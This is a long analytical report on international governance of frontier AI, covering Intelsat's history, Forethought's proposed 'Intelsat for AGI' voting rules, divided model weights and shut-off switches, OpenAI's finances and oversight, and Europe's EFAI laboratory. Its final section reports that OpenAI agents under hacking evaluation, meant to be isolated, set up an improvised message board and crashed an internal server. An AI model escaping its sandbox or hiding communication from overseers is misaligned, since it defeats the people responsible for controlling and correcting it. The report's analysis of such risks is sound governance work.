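The United States persuaded Intelsat to use geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and need cheaper ground stations than the design AT&T favoured. The satellites suited both developing countries and the American military. Gleason, an American telecommunications official, testified that Intelsat also spread the risks among telephone operators and counterbalanced Soviet strength in space. The Soviet Union founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

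Intelsat's other members received satellite service, a return on their capital and a say in decisions. They could also use inventions from the joint contracts without paying royalties, but only for the shared system. European governments had considered building a competitor but lacked the technology, so a minority vote was better than their realistic alternative. Unlike ITER's members, Intelsat's members had no guaranteed share of the manufacturing, because Intelsat spread contracts in proportion to quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery.

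Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how private satellite operators and fibre-optic cables then took away its customers. Rivals complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Its own decision-makers thought agreement among governments took too long in a changing market. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would privatise, and it transferred its satellites to a private company in July 2001, by which time it had 148 member countries.

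Congress had meanwhile passed the ORBIT Act, which set conditions for the privatisation. Via Satellite's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004) argued that this law let the United States impose its will on the other 145 countries. That goes a little too far, because Intelsat had already decided to privatise. But American regulators made the new company's licences depend on meeting the Act's conditions, which gave the United States power beyond its votes in Intelsat. The United States would have even more such power in an AI project that depended on American companies and data centres.

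Member states still meet in an Assembly of Parties, now part of a small treaty organisation called ITSO. In 2007 more than two-thirds of those present voted to protect orbital positions they regard as a common heritage, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). Political disagreements had weakened the idea of a single system long before privatisation. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, concluded that one agency could not accommodate its members' political interests once they understood the full potential of satellites. Governments that expect AI to transform their economies and armed forces may run into the same problem much sooner.

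### Forethought's version for AI

Forethought proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding states. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important to making advanced chips. Companies and other countries could invest later, but only countries would vote.

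The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI, and Forethought names OpenAI as a possible contractor. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Because the project would own the models, OpenAI would no longer decide what to release, though it could continue much of its present work. It might still have considerable influence over the member governments, which would need its engineers to explain what the models could do.

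Countries that did not join could stay "in good standing" by not attacking members and not attempting large training runs without permission. They would receive cheap but restricted access to models, a share of the profits and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Non-members that were not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The members would decide who was in good standing, so a non-member could lose these benefits through a vote in which it had little or no say.

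### Who would win a vote

Forethought would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

If all this equity carried votes, the United States could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need another 14.67 percentage points of the vote and the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

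The nine founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed to pass a proposal without other members' support. If a founder with more than a third of a percentage point dissented, the other eight would need votes from outside the group. Five founders with average shares would add only 9.4 percentage points to the American vote, so a proposal could satisfy the founders' rule and still fall short of two-thirds.

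The result changes if some of the equity does not count. Forethought's draft treaty denies companies a vote but does not specify whether their shares remain in the total. The draft also lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, but leaves unclear whether countries in good standing could vote their 10%.

| Equity included in the total | American share of the votes | Further share needed for two-thirds |
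|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| All except the 23% for later investors | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | None |

In the third case, companies would buy the entire 23% and the project would leave their shares out of the count. The American share would then be 52/77, just over two-thirds, and the founders' rule would be the only check on American power over major decisions. Other governments could prevent this by buying slightly more than one of the 23 percentage points, which would keep the American share below two-thirds.

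Forethought includes the founders' rule in its summary of the plan but leaves it out of the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If governments adopted that draft and excluded companies' shares, the United States could choose the contractor, publish model weights and amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. The omission may well be a mistake, but it would remove the plan's main protection for America's partners.

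The partners would also need to examine which decisions count as major. Forethought's list includes deployment, limits on the AI's built-in values, disputes over membership and enforcement of the agreement. It leaves out changes to the computing threshold, permission for training runs outside the project, and the budget, for which Comsat needed allied votes in 1964. Under the proposal as drafted, the United States could apparently let an American company train a frontier model over the objections of every other member.

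Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the governing board. The eight smaller founders would contribute less than 2% on average, and New Zealand, which has by far the smallest economy of the eight, would probably not get a seat if they paid according to income. Regional seats like Intelsat's would solve this problem for small founders and poorer countries.

Forethought favours an American majority because it doubts that the United States would join on other terms. In 1964 American negotiators accepted that their country's influence would shrink later, partly because they expected its technological lead to shrink too. The United States might refuse such a bargain over AI if it expected its lead to grow. Forethought suggests that the other founders could form a coalition before approaching Washington. They could offer money, talent and secure chip supplies, or threaten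 to withhold chipmaking equipment and close their markets.

OpenAI separates money from control more sharply than either version of Intelsat. The OpenAI Foundation's board uses its Class N stock to appoint all the company's directors, and no government or user has a vote. This lets OpenAI decide quickly and keeps foreign governments from directing its work. But if the Dutch government objected to a new model, it would have no formal part in OpenAI's decision, whereas in Forethought's organisation it could vote against the release and try to find allies.

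### Stopping a member from seizing the project

Under Forethought's plan, half the computing power would be in the United States. An American government that no longer wanted to obey the voting rules could order the operators of those data centres to ignore the other members, or send soldiers to seize them.

MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple calculation to argue that several governments are safer than one. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship, and four leaders would have to cooperate to do so, the chance falls to 0.2^4, or 0.16%. The benefit depends on how many leaders must cooperate, and under Forethought's plan the United States would need no partner for ordinary decisions.

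The calculation also assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent. In a comment on the note, Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. One movement might therefore win power in several member countries at once.

Forethought would back up the votes with physical controls by dividing the model weights among the founders and giving them shut-off switches for the data centres. Engineers could encrypt the weights and divide the key using a method called secret sharing, so that at least six of the nine founders would have to combine their shares to use the weights. The key is the value at zero of a fifth-degree polynomial, and each founder receives a different point on its curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five points leave every possible key equally likely.

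This protects a stored model better than one in use. Chips normally need the decrypted weights to produce answers, so whoever controls a working data centre may be able to copy the weights. The switches could stop a host from using the data centres, unless it had already disconnected the switches.

A founder with less than 2% of the votes might therefore be able to stop the project. Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If one could, any of the nine leaders could shut down the data centres by mistake or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce that danger but give a government that was seizing the project more time. The divided key could also be used against the United States, because six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without it. American negotiators would probably insist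 that no group could unlock them without American consent, which would give the United States a veto over use of the model.

As a further safeguard, the draft treaty requires that the AI's built-in values prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. Members would need their own experts to test this, since a contractor or host government might secretly train such a loyalty into the model.

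### A coalition without the United States

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that mid-sized economies would benefit from forming a coalition. Without one, it argues, they must either depend on American or Chinese AI, whose suppliers could restrict service or withhold their best models, or limit their use of AI and fall behind. Votes in such a coalition could be weighted without giving any country a majority, so members might still have to persuade one another. If decisions required two-thirds of the votes, however, any member with more than a third could block them.

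Computing power is the difficulty for a coalition without the United States or China. The initiative estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15%, the European Union 5% and all other countries about 5%. Even if every other country joined, the coalition would have less than a seventh of the American total. It could still compete with a single lab, because American capacity is split among several companies. The initiative expects existing and planned computing centres to be sufficient for frontier models within a few years, but thinks that keeping up would probably require much more investment.

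The initiative is more optimistic about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to American labs, and the coalition would have to persuade them to return. Even if the coalition never caught up, a credible joint project could give its members more leverage in negotiations with Washington. Forethought lists the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" among the ways to bring the United States into a shared project.

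### China and the case for wider membership

Forethought would not make China a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse. It would encourage China to join later and, to make that easier, leave Taiwan out of the founding group, though Taiwan could apply to join later too. If China bought the entire 23% available to later investors, it would have more votes than the eight smaller founders combined. If all nine founders agreed, they could still narrowly outvote China, even if every country in good standing sided with it.

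China would have little reason to accept this arrangement unless it feared being left behind. It would have to give up independent frontier training and receive neither a shut-off switch nor a part of the divided weights. But its absence would matter more than the Soviet Union's absence from Intelsat. A rival satellite network did not endanger Intelsat's members, whereas a rival Chinese AI project could push the AI group's members to cut corners on safety. An American-led group might therefore have to offer China founding rights if it wanted China to stop racing.

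In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries benefit from AI. He did not announce how members would vote or propose that the organization build frontier models. It would compete less with the laboratory Forethought proposes than with the benefits that proposal offers non-members, because a government that disliked restricted access to American-led AI could seek help from China instead.

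A body open to every country would have the best claim to act for humanity. The nine founding countries Forethought proposes contain only about 9% of the world's population. Forethought acknowledges that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but thinks it would be less feasible and could stall in the Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. If every UN member had one vote and major decisions required a two-thirds majority, 129 of the 193 members would have to approve each one.

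MacAskill and Hadshar make a more controversial argument for a small group of democracies. They cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join a shared AGI project. They also argue that expanding representation from one person to 100 million adds far more moral diversity than expanding it from hundreds of millions to eight billion.

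The survey measures public attitudes, which are weak evidence of how governments would vote in an international body. The argument about diversity may be right about the range of moral views, but it does not address conflicts of interest. Voters in nine rich countries could hold very different moral views and still agree to keep most of the profits.

Intelsat admitted nearly every country that wanted to join but left most decisions to a board of about 20. An AI body could make a similar compromise by letting all countries vote on the treaty and the distribution of benefits while a smaller group managed training and security. Poorer countries would gain most if the full membership could also reject any changes the smaller group later made to their access and profits. Intelsat's Assembly had no such power over commercial decisions.

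### Would more members make theft likelier?

Critics of a multinational project worry that every new member would bring more officials, engineers and computer networks that a spy could exploit. Widely shared copies of the model's weights would be hard to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that each member held a full copy and had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year would be about 9% with nine members and about 77% with Intelsat's 148.

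However, members would not need copies of the model if they used the project's servers, and only a few founders would hold parts of the key. The danger would then depend more on how many data centres ran the model and how many people had access to them than on the number of member countries. Forethought's plan to spread data centres among the founders is meant to prevent an American takeover, but it would add to this danger by increasing the number of sites.

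Wider membership could also reduce the motive for theft. A country with reliable access and a share of the profits has less need to steal the weights or build a competing model, and more to lose if the other members catch it trying. This argument is strongest for countries that mainly want AI's economic benefits, because a government that wanted military superiority might join and spy anyway.

Knowledge is harder to contain than model weights, because an engineer can remember a training method and use it elsewhere. Intelsat attracted European members partly by giving them access to technical information, though American arms-export rules still limited what Intelsat could obtain from military satellite programmes. An AI body could not safely share its most important methods as freely as Intelsat shared technical information. Forethought suggests giving a small number of founders full technical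 access and later members much less. As membership grew, more countries would then have to trust a laboratory they could not fully inspect.

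## Paying for computing power and staff

Intelsat's founders expected their satellite system to cost $200 million, or roughly $2 billion in today's money. OpenAI now spends $2 billion about every nine days. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. Governments that want an international AI body to match OpenAI's models must find money on this scale or give the body a cheaper task.

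### OpenAI's losses and its plans for a listing

The reported loss excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff. Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд*, citing The Wall Street Journal, values these shares at $2.6 billion for the quarter. However, part of OpenAI's spending goes to running models for existing customers, so the total overstates the cost of developing new ones.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic spends almost as much but loses far less. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $17 billion and its operating loss as $567 million, which implies costs of about $17.6 billion. A frontier lab can therefore come close to covering its costs, at least once it has enough business customers. A public lab that sold its models might eventually do the same, but its members would have to fund it until then.

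Investors have covered OpenAI's losses so far. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, the money raised in March would last about three years.

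OpenAI is finding it harder to raise new money. In November, it was discussing a round of about $30 billion that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. By early December, NTV reported that OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had found $11 billion so far.

OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026 and has told investors that it could take in $105 billion in 2027. But its annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was nearly 20% below the company's target.

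A stock market listing would give OpenAI another source of capital. The company filed a prospectus confidentially with the American securities regulator in June 2026, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. That month Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year" (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*). In September he ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He wanted to put safety and alignment first, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said that the company will be ready in 2027, but OpenAI has not set a date.

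Altman's explanation is plausible because the postponement came so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter, which also gave it financial reasons to wait, so the postponement is weak evidence that it puts safety before money.

### What investors, customers and partners want

Investors can attach conditions to their money, such as the one that would have left OpenAI in debt if it had not restructured. Public shareholders would each have less bargaining power, but they could sell their shares after a bad quarter, and OpenAI's managers are already preparing for that.

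On 3 December 2026 Brockman told staff that the company's most important measure would be "time-discounted revenue", which counts money expected soon for more than money expected later. Constantin reports that Brockman wants most projects to aim for results within six months instead of two years, with exceptions for long-term work such as drug development. Safety research that earns nothing and takes three years would score badly on this measure. Brockman also told staff to resist commercial pressures that "get in the way of the mission", and he promised to keep investing in safeguards. But revenue, which managers can check every day, is a clearer measure than any they have for progress towards benefiting humanity.

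Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has argued that investors also need to trust the company's restraint. According to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*, she said that OpenAI would hold back a model it thought too capable to release safely, and that it must be able to promise this in person to customers, regulators and governments. Shareholders have reason to fear a serious accident, but they can lose no more than their shares are worth. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the company was worth $1.25 trillion, other people would bear most of the loss.

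Customers influence what a lab builds and for whom. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, and businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue. Brockman told staff that if the same spending would attract more users in one region but more revenue in another, they should generally choose the revenue. He also wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build new abilities for paying customers first. He argues that their money funds the research that later makes those abilities cheaper for everyone. He may well be right, but this policy means that people in poor countries wait longest for the benefits, even though OpenAI's mission includes them.

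ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February 2026, although Altman had earlier called this a last resort, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*. Friar put advertising revenue at $3 billion a year in December, but warned that the estimate was based on a single day of heavy online shopping. Advertisers pay for people's attention, which gives a chatbot's developer a reason to prolong conversations even when a short answer would be more useful.

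A large partner has influence over a lab because it supplies things the lab can't quickly get elsewhere. Microsoft has provided OpenAI with capital and data centres, and it sells products that use OpenAI's models. It cannot appoint directors, but as a supplier of computing power it can affect the pace of OpenAI's work through prices and delivery dates. Under the partnership's terms, Microsoft also stood to gain from a late verification of AGI, because verification could end its rights to OpenAI's research methods before 2030.

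### How states would pay

Subscriptions from member states would free an international AI body from most commercial pressures. CERN's members pay whether or not it produces anything they can sell, so it loses no revenue when it postpones an experiment. An AI laboratory funded the same way could delay a model for safety work without upsetting investors. It would still have to satisfy finance ministries, which might ask what they had received for their money.

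CERN's annual budget is roughly 1.4 billion Swiss francs (about $1.7 billion), which OpenAI spends in little more than a week. CERN's costs are fairly steady because it uses its largest machines for decades. The cost of developing a frontier model, by contrast, grows 3.5-fold every year, according to *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations. If this continued for four years, the cost would grow 150-fold. Parliaments are unlikely to approve subscriptions that more than triple each year.

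At the same time, matching an existing model gets cheaper every year. A laboratory with a flat budget could therefore keep improving its models while falling further behind the best ones. Falling behind would matter little for many kinds of research, but it would ruin a plan to sell the world's most capable model.

Contributions in kind would cause fewer problems for an international AI institution than they did for ITER, whose members supply custom-made reactor parts. A government can contribute time on a computer it already owns, and researchers from other countries can use the same type of chip for many projects. But large training runs need thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, so 1,000 chips in each of seven countries are much less useful for such runs than 7,000 in one building.

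Selling equity, as Forethought proposes, would raise more money from governments that hoped to earn a return. It would also give those governments some of the same interests as OpenAI's investors. A finance ministry that expected dividends might object to a costly delay, and its government would have a vote.

### Paying staff under a treaty

Treaty organisations usually have formal pay scales. The United Nations follows the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations and bases pay on that of the best-paid national civil service. Under the UN Charter, recruiters should hire from as many countries as possible, but competence and integrity come first. Staff of treaty organisations often pay no national income tax on their salaries, but even senior officials earn only a few hundred thousand dollars a year and receive no shares.

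OpenAI can pay staff much more than a public laboratory can. If it had 10,000 employees, its third-quarter share awards would average $260,000 per employee, on top of salaries. CERN can recruit leading physicists on public pay because no company owns a comparable collider. But an AI engineer who wants to train large models can choose between several companies with more chips than a new public laboratory would have.

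An international body could compete for staff by offering freedom to publish, work on questions that companies neglect, and generous computing time for each researcher. These would be much harder to offer at a secret laboratory like MAGIC than at an open research institute.

The founders could also write a separate pay scale for technical staff into the treaty, although other international civil servants would probably ask for the same. Forethought's proposal avoids the problem by having the body hire companies, whose engineers would stay on company pay, but the body would need enough experts of its own to check the contractors' work. Governments could instead own a company that sets its own salaries, and Europe has now chosen a version of this.

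### Europe's attempts at a CERN for AI

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. A plan from the Centre for Future Generations (then called the International Center for Future Generations) would cost €30–35 billion over three years, making it one of the most expensive scientific projects ever. Its annual cost would still be less than OpenAI spent in two months of the third quarter of 2026.

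The Commission first put its money into computers. In February 2025 it launched InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* reports that this included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", very large AI data centres with around 100,000 chips each. The European Commission (2025) called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", but the resemblance is slight, because CERN runs its own accelerators for physicists working on common experiments, while a gigafactory would give companies, universities and public bodies access to computers for their separate projects.

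The plan now covers more sites but is moving slowly. In July 2026, the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). According to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, the Commission had set aside only €1 billion of its own contribution. It hopes to take another €4 billion from the EU's next long-term budget, which governments are still negotiating. Winners should learn of their awards in early 2027 and have 18 months to start operating, so the first gigafactories will probably open in the second half of 2028, more than three years after von der Leyen announced them.

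A joint laboratory took longer to appear. France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch a nonprofit European Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026. They wanted it to be the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world", though the OpenAI Foundation is far richer. CFG supported the plan because a nonprofit could try unusual research without pressure to "release or perish". It urged the founders to focus on AI models that people can understand and control, and to avoid making decisions by consensus.

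### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a laboratory project with the Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, calls it the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a name that no longer includes the word "Frontier", and describes it as combining public computing power with private investment.

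EFAI will have two parts, as Libnanews explains. The participating states are preparing the first, a European digital infrastructure consortium, which is a legal form that lets EU countries run digital projects together. The consortium will pool their computing time with any that the EU provides, and other countries may join. It will own the second part, a nonprofit company that hires researchers, chooses projects and divides the computing time among those projects.

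As at OpenAI, one body will control another, but the controlling body will belong to governments and its laboratory will not be run for profit. EFAI's industrial partners will contribute resources but are not named as owners. They will therefore have less formal power than OpenAI's shareholders, though the laboratory may still depend on their support.

An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for sharing public computing time. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee serve in a personal capacity. Like CERN's members, the founders have given scientists an early role in a project that governments will own.

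The laboratory's founders want to look beyond chatbots and develop models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, as well as new training methods, simulations and tools for scientific discovery. Earlier plans had similar priorities and also included AI agents, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. The founders are aiming for research too expensive for a university team but too far from a product for many investors. Neither Libnanews nor the Polish newspaper Super Express mentions safety research among the aims, although CFG had asked for work on control and reliability.

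The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. The founding partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The private partners have promised about €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. Spread evenly, that would be €160 million a year, less than OpenAI spends in a day.

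| Organisation or plan | Money | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20.9 billion spent in the third quarter of 2026 | $84 billion |
| Anthropic | $17.6 billion spent in the same quarter | $70 billion |
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | €30–35 billion proposed over three years | $12–13 billion |
| CERN | 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year | $1.7 billion |
| EFAI's private partners | €800 million promised over five years | $0.2 billion |

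AMD has a commercial interest in the project. It will also supply the chips for LUMI-AI, a European public supercomputer costing €387.8 million, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*. European researchers who write their software for AMD's chips may make those chips more attractive to other customers. That need not harm the research, and it could reduce Europe's dependence on Nvidia, the dominant supplier. But the laboratory's leaders should be free to use whichever chips best suit an experiment.

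The founders have not published how much of the private contribution is cash, which the laboratory needs for researchers' salaries, and how much is in kind, such as AMD's engineers and spare computing time. They also have not said which countries will provide the computing time or where the machines will be. They have promised open science but also hope that researchers will found companies, and they have not yet decided on licences for the laboratory's results or model weights. Each country must still complete its procedures for joining. The organisers plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027 and name more contributors then.

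### What 100 million GPU-hours can buy

The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI training. The contribution equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, it would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private partners' average contribution.

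| Computing resource | AI chips |
|---|---|
| EFAI's public computing time, if governments approve it | About 11,400 running continuously |
| Mistral's new data centre near Paris | 13,800 |
| Smaller planned EU gigafactory | 25,000–75,000 |
| Larger planned EU gigafactory | 40,000–100,000 |
| xAI's Colossus in Memphis, in 2025 | About 200,000 |

The figure for Mistral comes from aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. EFAI would thus have less computing power than one new data centre belonging to Mistral, a French company well behind OpenAI. The largest planned gigafactory would have almost nine times as many chips as EFAI, and Colossus, a frontier cluster built by Elon Musk's xAI, already had about 17 times as many in 2025. Frontier companies have continued to expand since then. These ratios are only rough because chips differ in speed.

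The same 100 million hours, if concentrated at one site, could run 100,000 chips for about six weeks, long enough for a serious training run. But no European public site has that many chips yet, and hours on ageing machines in several countries could not substitute for them. The most valuable thing governments could add may therefore be a right to reserve most of a gigafactory for a few weeks each year.

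EFAI could train a large model. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours in 2024 to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. EFAI's yearly allowance would cover three such runs, with a little left for experiments, and newer chips would do more computation per hour. But a model that matched Llama 3.1 would be years behind the best ones by 2027.

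Another European project is already attempting a model of that size. In June 2026 the Commission chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The group may use up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year. EFAI would gain little by duplicating this work.

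Competing with OpenAI's newest models would require far more computing power. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, EFAI's yearly allowance would be about 3.6 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory would need almost three years' allowance, with no other experiments, to reach the 10^27 operations at which Forethought would require permission for a training run. A lab that sold its model would also need more chips to answer customers' requests. EFAI could not offer a service on the scale of ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users.

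A hundred research teams could instead receive a million GPU-hours each, enough to run 114 chips all year. That is more than most university groups can use, and it is enough to test a new training method on small models or to build a specialised model for chemistry or weather. The teams could also study published models in detail, since examining a model usually takes much less computing power than training one. A public laboratory with EFAI's budget could make real contributions to AI safety this way if its leaders chose to.

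A breakthrough would create a harder problem. Suppose EFAI's researchers found a promising method but needed 20 times as much computing power to test it at full scale. The governments could pay more, a company could take over the work, or the laboratory could publish the method and let OpenAI and others test it first. CFG reports that the original plan was to hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over". OpenAI's founders similarly turned to private capital. If Europe's governments want a different result, they should decide before the laboratory opens whether investors can buy its most important discoveries and what the public would receive in return.

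## Holding the organisation to account

Funders can influence a laboratory in advance by attaching conditions to their money. Correcting it after a mistake takes four other powers: to get information about what happened, to demand reasons from the people responsible, to impose a penalty or remedy, and to remove leaders who will not change course. Each power depends on the others. For example, a board that can dismiss a chief executive but cannot see what the engineers are doing will rarely know when to act.

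| Power | Who holds it at OpenAI | Who would hold it in a treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| To get information | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), two attorneys general, and the other side in a lawsuit | The council of member states and its auditors |
| To demand reasons | The Foundation's board, attorneys general and other regulators | The council, and national parliaments through their own ministers |
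| To impose a penalty or remedy | The SSC, by delaying a release; courts | The council, by withholding money; staff tribunals and arbitrators |
| To remove leaders | The Foundation's board; shareholders, for some of the PBC's directors | The council |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. As directors of a nonprofit, they answered to no shareholders and needed nobody's permission to dismiss him.

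The board had not prepared for the reaction to its firing of Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, including Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed him. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, which made the threat credible. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within days Altman had his job back, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner had left the board.

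The directors gave the staff almost no explanation for removing Altman, so it was easy to believe they had no good one. WSOC-TV reported that Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

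OpenAI's old board had full legal power to remove the chief executive but failed, because the staff and main supplier of computing power could take the business elsewhere. An international AI body that hired one company to build its models, as Forethought proposes, would have the same weakness. Its council could dismiss the director, but if the contractor's engineers sided with the director, the council would need another contractor ready to take over.

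OpenAI (2024) announced its next internal oversight body, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), in May of that year. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so he would help judge the safety of his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when Kolter became its chair.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, alleging that they "stole a charity" by building a business on it. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove both men and undo the restructuring. No government body has asked for such drastic remedies.

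On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. California law allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so any harm had to fall after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives November 2021 as the cut-off for a third claim. Musk testified that he did not understand the full change at OpenAI until much later, but the jurors decided that he had known enough by 2021. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

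Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, while Musk insisted that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. The verdict was about dates, so it supports neither claim. Some evidence did favour OpenAI. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created great value for the nonprofit.

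Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and his lawyer said in May that he was preparing the case. In July, International Business Times Australia still described the appeal as something Musk had promised. By then, the Ninth Circuit had received an appeal in a separate dispute, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. According to SFist, the May verdict left open whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when they raised money.

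The lawsuit produced no remedy, but testimony in it revealed that the SSC had formally delayed two models, according to Kolter, and provided much of what the public knows about directors' outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on court documents to describe a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after its agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Altman also had stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI. A committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

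### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's overseers faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from the company's own disclosures. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models that should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. By 12 May its agents had begun using an improvised message board. One team noticed but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

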